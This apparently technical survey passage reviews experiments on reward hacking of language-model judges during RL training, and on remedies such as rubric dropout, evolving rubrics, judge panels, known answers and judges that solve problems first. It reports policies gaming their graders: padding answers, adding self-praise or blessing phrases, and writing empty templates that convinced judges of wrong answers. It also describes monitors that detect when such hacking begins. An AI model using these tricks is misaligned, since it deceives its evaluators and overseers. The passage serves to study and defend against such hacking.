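GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. This suggests that the policy didn't discover a dramatic trick like the invented rules in the Meta and Yale experiment. It may have just written answers that touched on more topics, which a lenient judge then credited with details they lacked. However, GPT-5.4 was asked why the judge had failed, not what the policy had done to persuade it, so this analysis could easily miss manipulation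 that looks deliberate.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models grade every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised the *self-internalization gap*, a measure that needs no outside judge. It compares how the policy behaves when it is given the rubric with how it behaves during training, when it isn't.

They first put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then use the policy to calculate how probable those same answers are with the rubric present and with it removed:

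gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −1.0 with it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74 percent as probable without the rubric as with it. If training teaches the policy to write without the rubric as it would with it, the gap moves toward zero. If the policy drifts toward answers that merely satisfy a lenient judge, the gap should stop closing or widen again.

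In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, both peaked at step 250 with the 7B policy and at step 200 with the 14B policy. With the 32B policy, the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's reward. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every main run, so it didn't help decide when to stop.

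Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 percent of the best panel reward in these medical runs, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping at the peak of the judge's reward. The difference is small because the panel's reward declined slowly after its peak. The gap would be a more useful signal in a longer run with a steeper decline, if it remained accurate there.

The measure works only if the policy still writes good answers when it sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the weak-judge runs. In medicine, the panel gave answers written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy never scored above about 0.38 without it. Even the untrained model scored roughly twice as high with the rubric as any trained version did without it.

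A trainer could therefore use the gap to detect when a judge's errors have come to dominate, but not to detect a poor rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, while the answers got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare medical answers written before and after training with gpt-oss-120b. When the panel graded with the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of questions. When it compared the answers without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

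| Quality, rated without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a particular format. Less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content, and under 4 percent required the judge to verify that the answer was correct. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way an answer might mislead.

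Accordingly, training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria it met slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

This is also reward hacking, but it doesn't depend on a mistake by the judge. A judge that applied these rubrics perfectly would still reward an extra paragraph for mentioning one more listed fact, and would rarely penalize the padding around it. With a better judge, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science, but the trained policy still lost most comparisons in both fields.

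However, the instructions for the comparison without a rubric penalized the number of false claims, so a longer answer would lose points even if the proportion of false claims stayed the same. They told the panel to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to give the lowest mark for correctness to any answer with five or more false claims, however many true claims it contained. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual questions through training, they found almost no correlation between meeting presence criteria and the proportion of false claims. No doctors compared the answers. The evidence is strong that answers became bloated, but not that individual claims became less reliable.

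HealthBench scores did little to reveal the problem. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b raised its HealthBench score by almost half, but when the panel rated its answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, the overall rating fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. An independent benchmark can miss the same problems as the training reward if it also mainly checks what an answer includes.

### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

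In an ordinary run, nobody knows the exact step at which hacking begins, so nobody can test whether a monitor notices it in time. Wang and colleagues built their planted-bias environment, CHERRL, partly to provide that date. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model with two copies of a larger Qwen model as judges. One gave an ordinary rubric score, and the other looked for a single planted feature:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × bonus, where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise

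The average difference between the reward and the ordinary score is therefore half the share of answers that contain the feature. Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which both this difference and the feature's frequency among the highest-scoring answers reached set thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. To reach the middle threshold for the difference, 0.10, about a fifth of all answers had to contain the feature.

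By this definition, onset is when a shortcut spreads, which may happen before any loss of quality. The table gives the onset for the six settings in which hacking occurred. VerInstruct is a set of instruction-following tasks.

| Tasks | Planted preference | Onset | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | blessing phrases | step 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular words | step 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
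| VerInstruct | particular words | step 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | a fixed structure | step 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | step 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | step 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Suppose it appears in 10 percent of successful answers and 20 percent of unsuccessful ones. The odds are 0.1 ÷ 0.9 and 0.2 ÷ 0.8, so the ratio is 0.44. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

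The policy discovered features with low ratios much later. A plausible reason is that training initially favored good answers, which made self-praise rarer and gave the judge fewer chances to reward it. This adds to Lyu and colleagues' idea of exposure, because the ordinary part of the reward can raise or lower the frequency of a trick before the judge's error has much effect. Six settings are too few to establish the relationship firmly, and even these six don't follow it exactly.

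Most shortcuts spread quickly once discovered, but the fixed structure took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring answers. When Wang and colleagues instructed the untrained model to use that structure, it succeeded only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. A more capable policy might have exploited the same bias much sooner.

The damage was sometimes severe. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. But several hacked policies scored about as well as before on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that a language model grades.

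### Finding the onset from training records

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language-model agent could find these dates. The agent saw the questions, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, wrote code to count the suspected feature, and looked for the step at which it had spread.

The best version found hacking in all six runs, with dates that were off by 120 steps in total, or 20 per run on average. General coding agents given the same records also found hacking in every run but dated it less accurately, with total errors between 198 and 420 steps.

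A simpler monitor did much worse, missing the hacking in three of the six runs. It examined three answers, along with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and judged each step separately. Showing it the rewards didn't help. A polite closing phrase looks suspicious only when a reader notices that nearly every answer now includes it.

These results are encouraging for checks on a finished run. They are weaker evidence about live monitoring, because the agent could look at late answers, where the shortcut was obvious, and work backward. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The planted features were also easy to count, unlike the partly met criteria and loose matches that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

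### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), another group led from Scale AI, tried to make the rubric less predictable to the policy. They trained Qwen3 policies on the same kind of medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on questions from other sources and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it is affordable for periodic tests but not for grading every training answer.

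With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for the 8B policy on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy kept rising to 72 percent, and the gap between the judges' scores widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about scientific research, the stronger judge's score fell almost 22 points from its peak.

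Yang and colleagues' remedy, also called *rubric dropout*, randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each training step. Within a step, all answers to the same question are graded with the same shortened rubric, because GRPO compares them with one another. Testing always uses the full rubric. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8B policy, and the last column shows how much higher GPT-4o-mini's scores are.

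| Test questions | Criteria dropped | Peak score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Gap between judges, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| HealthBench | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| HealthBench | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| ResearchQA | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| ResearchQA | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| ResearchQA | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

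Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the ResearchQA score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The advantage persisted when Yang and colleagues extended training to two full passes through the data. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, and dropout helped smaller policies less consistently. The researchers ran each condition only once.

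Dropping criteria at random has a limited effect because, before GRPO's scaling step, dropping each criterion with probability *f* multiplies an answer's expected advantage by 1 − *f*, whether the answer is honest or not. It does change how noisy the reward is. An answer that owes its advantage to one heavily weighted criterion gets an erratic reward, because that criterion is often missing, while an answer that is better on many criteria gets a steadier one. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation. A trick still earns reward whenever its criterion is present and is never penalized.

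Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria both reward tidy organization and the trainer drops each independently with probability 0.5, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Dropping them as one block removes both half the time. Dropping similar criteria in blocks raised the stronger judge's score further at every model size.

Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite strategy, giving more weight to criteria on which answers to the same question differ most. This produced the lowest late score of any medical run, 27.0 percent. They suggest that the policy may be learning to game these same criteria. Both judges graded with the benchmark's rubric in all of these tests, so the results concern grading errors and don't show whether dropout helps with criteria missing from the rubric.

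### Writing new criteria during training

A trainer can also change what the rubric contains. Shao, Asai and colleagues did this in *DR Tulu* (2026) for an 8B research agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers with citations. Each question starts with criteria that a language model wrote from search results, and these stay in use throughout training. At every step, the policy writes eight answers, and GPT-4.1 compares the answers and the sources the policy found to propose a few new criteria.

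Some of the new criteria reward strengths that the old ones did not cover. Others penalize bad habits, such as copying long passages from sources to make citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers on all the criteria. The system then deletes any new criterion on which all eight answers score the same. For each question, it keeps at most the five new criteria with the largest spread of scores. The judge's weights stay fixed, so only its instructions change.

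Over 4,000 training steps, the agent's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6. The evidence that the changing rubrics limited hacking is much weaker. Without them, the average was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew during training. This could mean that the policy was exploiting the fixed rubric, or that the new criteria taught it more. Shao and colleagues favor the second explanation and did not track the training judge's score against a stronger judge's.

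The direct demonstration of changing rubrics is a small run with a single request for a survey article about a method of combining language models with search. The starting rubric had one criterion, that the answer mention the first paper on the method. The policy began to include irrelevant Python code. With changing rubrics, GPT-4.1 wrote criteria against the code, and the code became less common. This shows the mechanism can work, but almost any additional criterion would improve on that starting rubric.

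Shao and colleagues also found that the runs with the highest training reward did not always score best on benchmarks, and they list hacking of the training judge's preferences as a possible cause. Their citation reward illustrates the same risk. They dropped it after step 650 because citation quality had leveled off and was slow to compute, but restored it at step 3,350 because citations had deteriorated.

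GPT-4.1's instructions exclude criteria that apply equally to all the answers it compares, so the method misses a trick that appears in all eight, as one did in nearly all of the Llama policy's answers at Meta and Yale. Keeping the criteria with the largest spread also resembles the weighting that did worst in Yang and colleagues' experiment, although DR Tulu combines this selection with new criteria.

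A newer system focuses even more on telling answers apart. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one 8B model both to answer questions and to write rubrics, with a frozen 1.7B judge. When they alternated between the two tasks on a fixed schedule, the share of answer groups with identical rewards, which give the policy no training signal, rose to 44 percent by step 1,000. Their method instead switches to rubric training whenever too many groups earn uniformly high rewards. This kept the share below 25 percent late in training and raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 71.3 to 73.0.

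These results show that the rubrics separated answers better, but not whether the policy hacked the judge less. The rubric writer earns reward for criteria that widen the score gap between two answers while keeping the judge's original ranking. The pairs come from groups whose scores were nearly equal, so that ranking may be close to arbitrary. If the judge ranked a pair wrongly, training favors criteria that widen the gap in the wrong direction.

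## Self-grading, a crowd of judges and a few known answers

DR Tulu changed the rubrics it gave to a fixed judge. A trainer can also use a *live judge*, whose weights change at every training step, usually because it is the policy itself. The judge might then improve along with the policy, but it also has all of the policy's blind spots.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, compared live and frozen judges on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that Wang used. Self-grading worked very well at first. As training continued, the policy learned to fool the live judge, and later a crowd of four judges. Showing the judge the correct answer to a small share of the problems prevented the collapse.

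### The probability of "Yes" as a reward

The policy, a four-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-4B-Base, writes a solution and puts the final answer in a box. A program then builds a second prompt from the problem, the solution and the boxed answer, and adds the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge replies "Yes". The judge doesn't reason first, and the reward doesn't use a known answer.

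The logarithm makes the reward most sensitive when the probability of "Yes" is low. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds only 0.01. The policy writes six solutions for each problem. The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The updates change how the policy writes solutions. They don't train it to answer the grading question, so a live judge changes only as a side effect.

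Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost as fast as in runs that used the known answers as the reward. The speed suggests that the model could already solve most of these problems and mainly learned to do so reliably in the required format. Wang's policies gained almost nothing from judges that answered much the same question, so the starting model matters a lot.

Rentschler and Roberts then replaced the live judge with a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training, which made little difference. They conclude that reinforcement learning had little effect on the model's ability to grade, even though its accuracy at solving the problems had tripled.

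Frozen judges from other model families also worked at first, and the choice of judge mattered less than the choice of policy. With two of them, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and began to fall before the run ended. The longer runs all included the live judge, so the experiment can't show whether a frozen copy would eventually have failed.

### What happened after the plateau

Rentschler and Roberts then continued the live-judge run far past the point where accuracy had leveled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic and less and less related to the problem. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others used empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever the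 survey suggests.

In one problem, a restaurant delivers free for orders of at least $18. Danny has ordered two burgers at $3.20 each, two portions of fries at $1.90 each and two milkshakes at $2.40 each, and the question is how much more he must spend to get free delivery. His order costs $15, so the answer is $3. The policy output the answer 12 before any calculation. It then gave the cost of the order as $18 and wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

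Stopping at the peak would have avoided the collapse but left the judge's weakness in place.

### Four judges instead of one

If each judge has different weaknesses, a trick that fools one should fail with the others. To test this, Rentschler and Roberts combined the live judge with frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. They used the average of the four judges' log-probabilities of "Yes" as the reward.

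With this average, one judge's very low probability can sharply lower the policy's reward. Suppose three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The plain average of the probabilities is 0.68, but the average of their logarithms is −1.23, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.29.

The reward curve was smoother than with one judge because some of the judges' erratic swings canceled out, but training still collapsed. The policy again found empty templates that most of the judges endorsed. One firm objection would have lowered the reward sharply, so the rising reward suggests that even the most skeptical judge raised few of them.

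### Showing the judge some of the answers

The fix that lasted was to put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a random share of the problems. The policy had no access to these answers. Accuracy stayed stable through the long run when 10 percent of the problems were treated this way, and declined only slightly with 1 percent.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's notion of correctness. But the updates don't train the judge's verdicts directly, so the form of the reward may be a better explanation. Consider two late groups of solutions, with invented probabilities:

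| Judge's prompt | "Yes" for a polished wrong solution | "Yes" for a plain correct solution | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the answer | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 in favor of the wrong one |
| With the answer | 0.001 | 0.99 | 6.9 in favor of the correct one |

The second difference is almost 170 times as large as the first, so one problem with a known answer could outweigh 99 problems without one. Standard GRPO would remove most of this imbalance, because dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups a similar spread. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, 1 percent may be far too little for a trainer who uses standard GRPO.

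Egashira and colleagues had less success in their arithmetic experiment, where using an exact verifier on one step in ten didn't prevent the run's collapse. They put the exact verdicts in separate steps, while Rentschler and Roberts mixed them in with the other problems. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains the different results.

### Lessons for a hybrid reward

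The programmatic checks in a hybrid reward already provide some known answers. The experiment suggests mixing checkable tasks into every part of training, even if they make up a small share. Trainers can also use known answers to retrain the judge or correct its scores, but in this experiment a line in the judge's prompt was enough.

This was easier than it would be in most hybrid systems because the problems with and without known answers came from the same collection and the policy couldn't tell them apart. A trick that failed on one kind therefore became less common on both. But if the checkable tasks are mathematics and the others are essays, the policy can learn to solve the mathematics without tricks and still use flattery to raise its essay scores.

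The known answer was also enough to determine whether a response was correct. In the retailer's sales report, a program can check only the figure, so there is no known answer against which to check the judge's assessment of the explanation.

Even a judge that has the correct answer can be fooled, as were the judges that accepted a lone "{" as an answer in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. A program that compares the answers directly is safer where the answer format allows it.

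A judge can still catch faults that a check on the final answer misses. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the policy the correct answer along with each training problem, then replaced it with a random number at test time. Policies trained with exact matching, or with a judge asked "Is the answer correct?", tended to justify whatever number they were given. One correctly calculated a total of 366 downloads, then changed the third month's figure from 126 to 300 to match the 540 given in the prompt. When the judge was instead asked whether the whole solution led logically from the question to an answer, the policy ignored the false hints and got more than 80 percent of the problems right.

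They also tried a hybrid reward on questions about short texts. It combined an exact match with the known answer and the live judge's assessment of whether the text supported the answer. They rescaled both parts to the same mean and spread so that neither would dominate.

| Reward | Accuracy on eight reading datasets | Accuracy on FaithEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.8% | 28.2% |
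| Exact match | 62.1% | 61.8% |
| Exact match and judge | 57.0% | 70.4% |

FaithEval tests whether a model sticks to a text that contradicts common knowledge. The judge's part of the reward improved this skill but lowered ordinary accuracy. Nearly two thirds of the loss came from one dataset, DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7 to 24.2 percent. DROP questions often require counting or adding figures from the text, so the judge may have treated calculated answers as unsupported. The experiment didn't test whether the hybrid reward would keep working in a much longer run.

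### How much a crowd can help

The failure of the four-judge crowd follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose *m* judges score the same answers, each judge's error has variance *s*², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance *rs*², and an individual part, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by *m*:

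variance of the mean error = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *m*)

For four judges with a correlation of 0.5, this gives *s*²(0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 0.625*s*². The typical size of the error, its standard deviation, falls by only 21 percent, whereas four independent judges would halve it. The table shows how much of the variance remains for other panels.

| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.39 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
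| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 54% | 63% |
| 9 | 11% | 46% | 56% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 39% | 50% |

The middle column uses a measured value from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation, *r*, of 0.39. A panel of *m* judges does as well as *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent judges, which here is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2.

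The nine-model panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and its best member alone on 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9 percent of the items. These models weren't judging answers from a policy that had learned to fool them, so a panel in a long training run may do worse.

The formula covers errors that vary around an average of zero. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share. If every judge gives 0.4 extra points for invented robustness tests, as in the sales report, the average of a thousand judges will also be 0.4 points too high.

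### Averages, minimums and unanimous votes

A trainer doesn't have to average the scores. The reward can be the lowest score in the panel, or it can depend on whether every judge approves. Here are three answers with invented scores from four judges, where a judge approves an answer that it gives at least 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Minimum | All approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, but one judge is too harsh | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.4 | no |
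| A trick that fools three judges | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.3 | no |
| A trick that fools all four | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | yes |

Averaging ranks the first trick above the sound answer, because three judges' mistaken high scores outweigh one judge's correct low score. Taking the minimum ranks those two correctly. Requiring unanimity rejects both, which blocks the trick but doesn't train the policy to prefer the sound answer. All three rules give the highest reward to the trick that fools every judge.

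The stricter rules have drawbacks. The minimum is always a single judge's score, so it loses much of the noise reduction that averaging provides. With four independent, normally distributed errors, the minimum has a standard deviation of 0.70*s*, compared with 0.50*s* for the average. The harshest judge also sets the score, even when that judge is wrong.

Requiring a unanimous vote rejects many good answers. If four judges each accept 90 percent of correct answers and err independently, all four accept only 66 percent of them. Requiring unanimity also turns graded scores into a yes-or-no reward, so there are more groups in which every answer gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing. Any of these panels needs four judgments per answer instead of one.

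### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

Researchers tested these rules on reward models before prompted language models became common judges. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment, using a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the examples.

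They compared the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

In picking the best of up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the disagreement penalty prevented any decline in true quality, but the plain average did not when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone only reduced the decline. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which limited improvement.

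Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five models disagreed. With the plain average, the variance of their scores grew to between two and three times its initial size during training, because the policy was exploiting models that overrated its answers. It grew much less with the disagreement penalty. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model were too alike, so at each of three sizes they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. Reward models of the same size had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But once a policy had trained against one of them, they disagreed about the policy's answers, especially if they came from different pretrained models.

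Panels built from different pretrained models did best. In one summarization test, a larger reward model preferred the summary chosen by such a panel over the starting policy's summary 90 percent of the time. The figure was 87.3 percent for a panel built on one pretrained model and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. Averaging the panel's scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum did worse overall.

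Even the more varied panels shared some errors. Policies trained to be helpful began to write lists in about half their answers, although only 8 percent of the human-rated examples had that format. Summaries roughly doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became short and vague when the goal was factual accuracy. Every panel member rewarded the change in each case. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that models can agree far from their training data because they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

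The two studies differ partly because Coste and colleagues generated their preference labels with a reward model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences. Random mislabeling is close to the best case for an ensemble, because much of the resulting error differs from one reward model to the next. Human preferences can lead every reward model to learn the same mistaken rule, such as that longer answers are better.

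### The theory of when averaging helps

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a policy that is optimal for the average score of *n* reward models, drawn independently from the same training process, given a penalty on drift. It proves that as *n* grows, the policy's true quality converges to the level that the process's average reward would produce, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √*n*. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, that level is the best attainable quality. If the reward models share a bias, adding more of them brings the policy closer to one that fully exploits the bias.

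They also show why longer or more aggressive optimization makes a fixed bias more harmful. In the optimal policy, if the judge overrates an answer by *b*, the answer's probability relative to an equally good, correctly scored answer is multiplied by e^(*b*/λ), where λ is the weight of the drift penalty. For an error of 0.4, the factor is 7 when λ is 0.2 and 55 when λ is 0.1. Real training runs move toward this optimum without reaching it.

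Disagreement among the judges is a poor warning sign of such a bias. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If all of them give a poor answer the same high score, they disagree no more than they would about an excellent one, so detecting the error still requires evidence from outside the panel.

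Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 solutions to each GSM8K problem. Averaging all five models' scores selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than using single models, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate rules, including taking the minimum score, reliably beat the average. Only 3 percent of the solutions were correct, so the test may have been too hard to show differences between the rules. Together with the 2023 results, this test suggests that choosing judges with different errors matters more than how their scores are combined.

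### A hidden answer key

Zhou's self-grading experiment, the source of the earlier evidence on shared blind spots, shows how far judges' verdicts can differ from the truth. The 4B model wrote four solutions to each training problem. Training then used pairs of these solutions, one accepted and one rejected, to make accepted solutions more likely. Zhou hid the correct answers from both the policy and the judge and used them only to measure accuracy.

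After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 percent of the solutions to the test problems, up from 72 percent, but accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. In a control run with exact matching as the reward, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, so using the judge's verdicts as the reward had caused the rise in acceptance.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou made the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. This left plenty of room for hacking, since the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. That share was about 0.8, and the gap reached 0.735. When the policy could reason at length, its accuracy was 84 percent and the gap was only 0.086.

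Zhou concludes that the danger is greatest when a policy makes many mistakes. But Rentschler and Roberts' policy had passed 90 percent accuracy before it collapsed. High accuracy limits the damage only while it lasts, and over a long run a policy can learn to replace correct answers with wrong ones that score better.

Even in the mildest of three runs, Zhou's strict three-family panel accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers after training. If the judges had made their errors independently, at the same individual rates, the panel would have accepted 47 percent. Most of the failure therefore came from each judge's high false-positive rate, and the rest from the judges' tendency to accept the same wrong answers.

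That panel only checked answers from a policy that had trained on its own verdicts. When Zhou instead used the strict panel, which required unanimity, as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, while accuracy didn't change. The false-positive rate of a larger Qwen judge outside the panel also rose, from 56 to 85 percent. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that convinced judges both inside and outside the panel.

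These runs were short, and the outcome varied. With a Gemma model as policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a trainer who got one of the good runs might have trusted the method.

### Having the judge solve the problem first

The remedy that worked, having the judge write down its own answer first, dates back at least to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). That paper found that GPT-4 could be misled by wrong answers to problems it solved correctly when asked separately. Telling it to reason step by step wasn't enough, because it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. The paper proposed having GPT-4 solve the problem independently, then grade the answer using its own solution as a reference.

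Zhou gives a simple limit on how often such a judge can be fooled. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The 4B judge solved 93 percent of them, so the limit was 7 percent, and its measured false-positive rate was 1.2 percent. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, its rate had been ten times the limit, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its calculations.

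The method also worked as a reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the policy's accuracy at mathematics hardly changed, so preventing hacking wasn't enough to improve it.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

The 7 percent limit comes entirely from the judge's ability. A judge that solves only 20 percent of the problems has a limit of 80 percent, which gives almost no protection. Zhou tested weaker judges on programming problems. Each judge chose among 16 programs, and Zhou measured how far the judge's approval of its choices exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. Solving the problem first reduced this excess from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8B judge but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7B judge.

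A wrong solution also makes the judge reject good answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), researchers gave judges deliberately false solutions to physics questions. The judges gave some correct answers almost no marks because they differed from the false solution. The false solutions affected the judges' ranking of the answers less than the marks, but a reward that requires an exact match only counts each answer as right or wrong, so it can't preserve that ranking.

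This becomes a problem when the policy overtakes the judge. Suppose a judge solves 66 percent of the problems, as the one in Google DeepMind's debate experiment did, and always gives the same answer to the same problem. A perfect policy would match it on 66 percent of the problems and earn an average reward of 0.66, while a policy that copied the judge's answers, mistakes included, would earn 1. Training would therefore pull a better policy back down to the judge's level.

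Letting the judge solve each problem several times helps a little. The policy then gets the most reward by giving the judge's most common answer, which is usually right more often than a single attempt. But it still isn't rewarded for doing better than that. A judge that only reads solutions can recognize a correct one it could not have found, which is how DeepMind's policy came to surpass its judge. Solving the problem first makes the judge harder to persuade but removes this advantage.

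A live judge can improve with the policy, but training can still collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) tested a version in which the reward is agreement with the majority of the policy's own answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, it did about as well as training with known answers. On a harder set, accuracy at first rose just as fast and reached 75 percent of the final accuracy from training with known answers, but then it collapsed.

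The policy can raise this reward without solving anything by making its answers more alike. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why the model can end up giving the same answer to every problem. All the problems share the model's weights, so an update that makes an answer more common on one problem can make it slightly more common on others. While the model is still unsure of many answers, majority voting amplifies this drift. In a small model, removing the shared direction of change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. A judge that solves each problem before grading therefore resists hacking only if the policy's training can't change the judge's solutions, which is a reason to freeze the judge.

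Known answers help here too, but they don't guarantee stability. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used true labels for selected problems in majority-vote training. Choosing those problems with an idealized rule that favored ones where the majority was wrong substantially reduced the collapse. But without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, one model still tended to collapse, although it reached a higher peak first. A small share of known answers may therefore be enough in one setup but not in another, and a trainer can't tell which from the reward alone.

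## Retraining the judge between rounds

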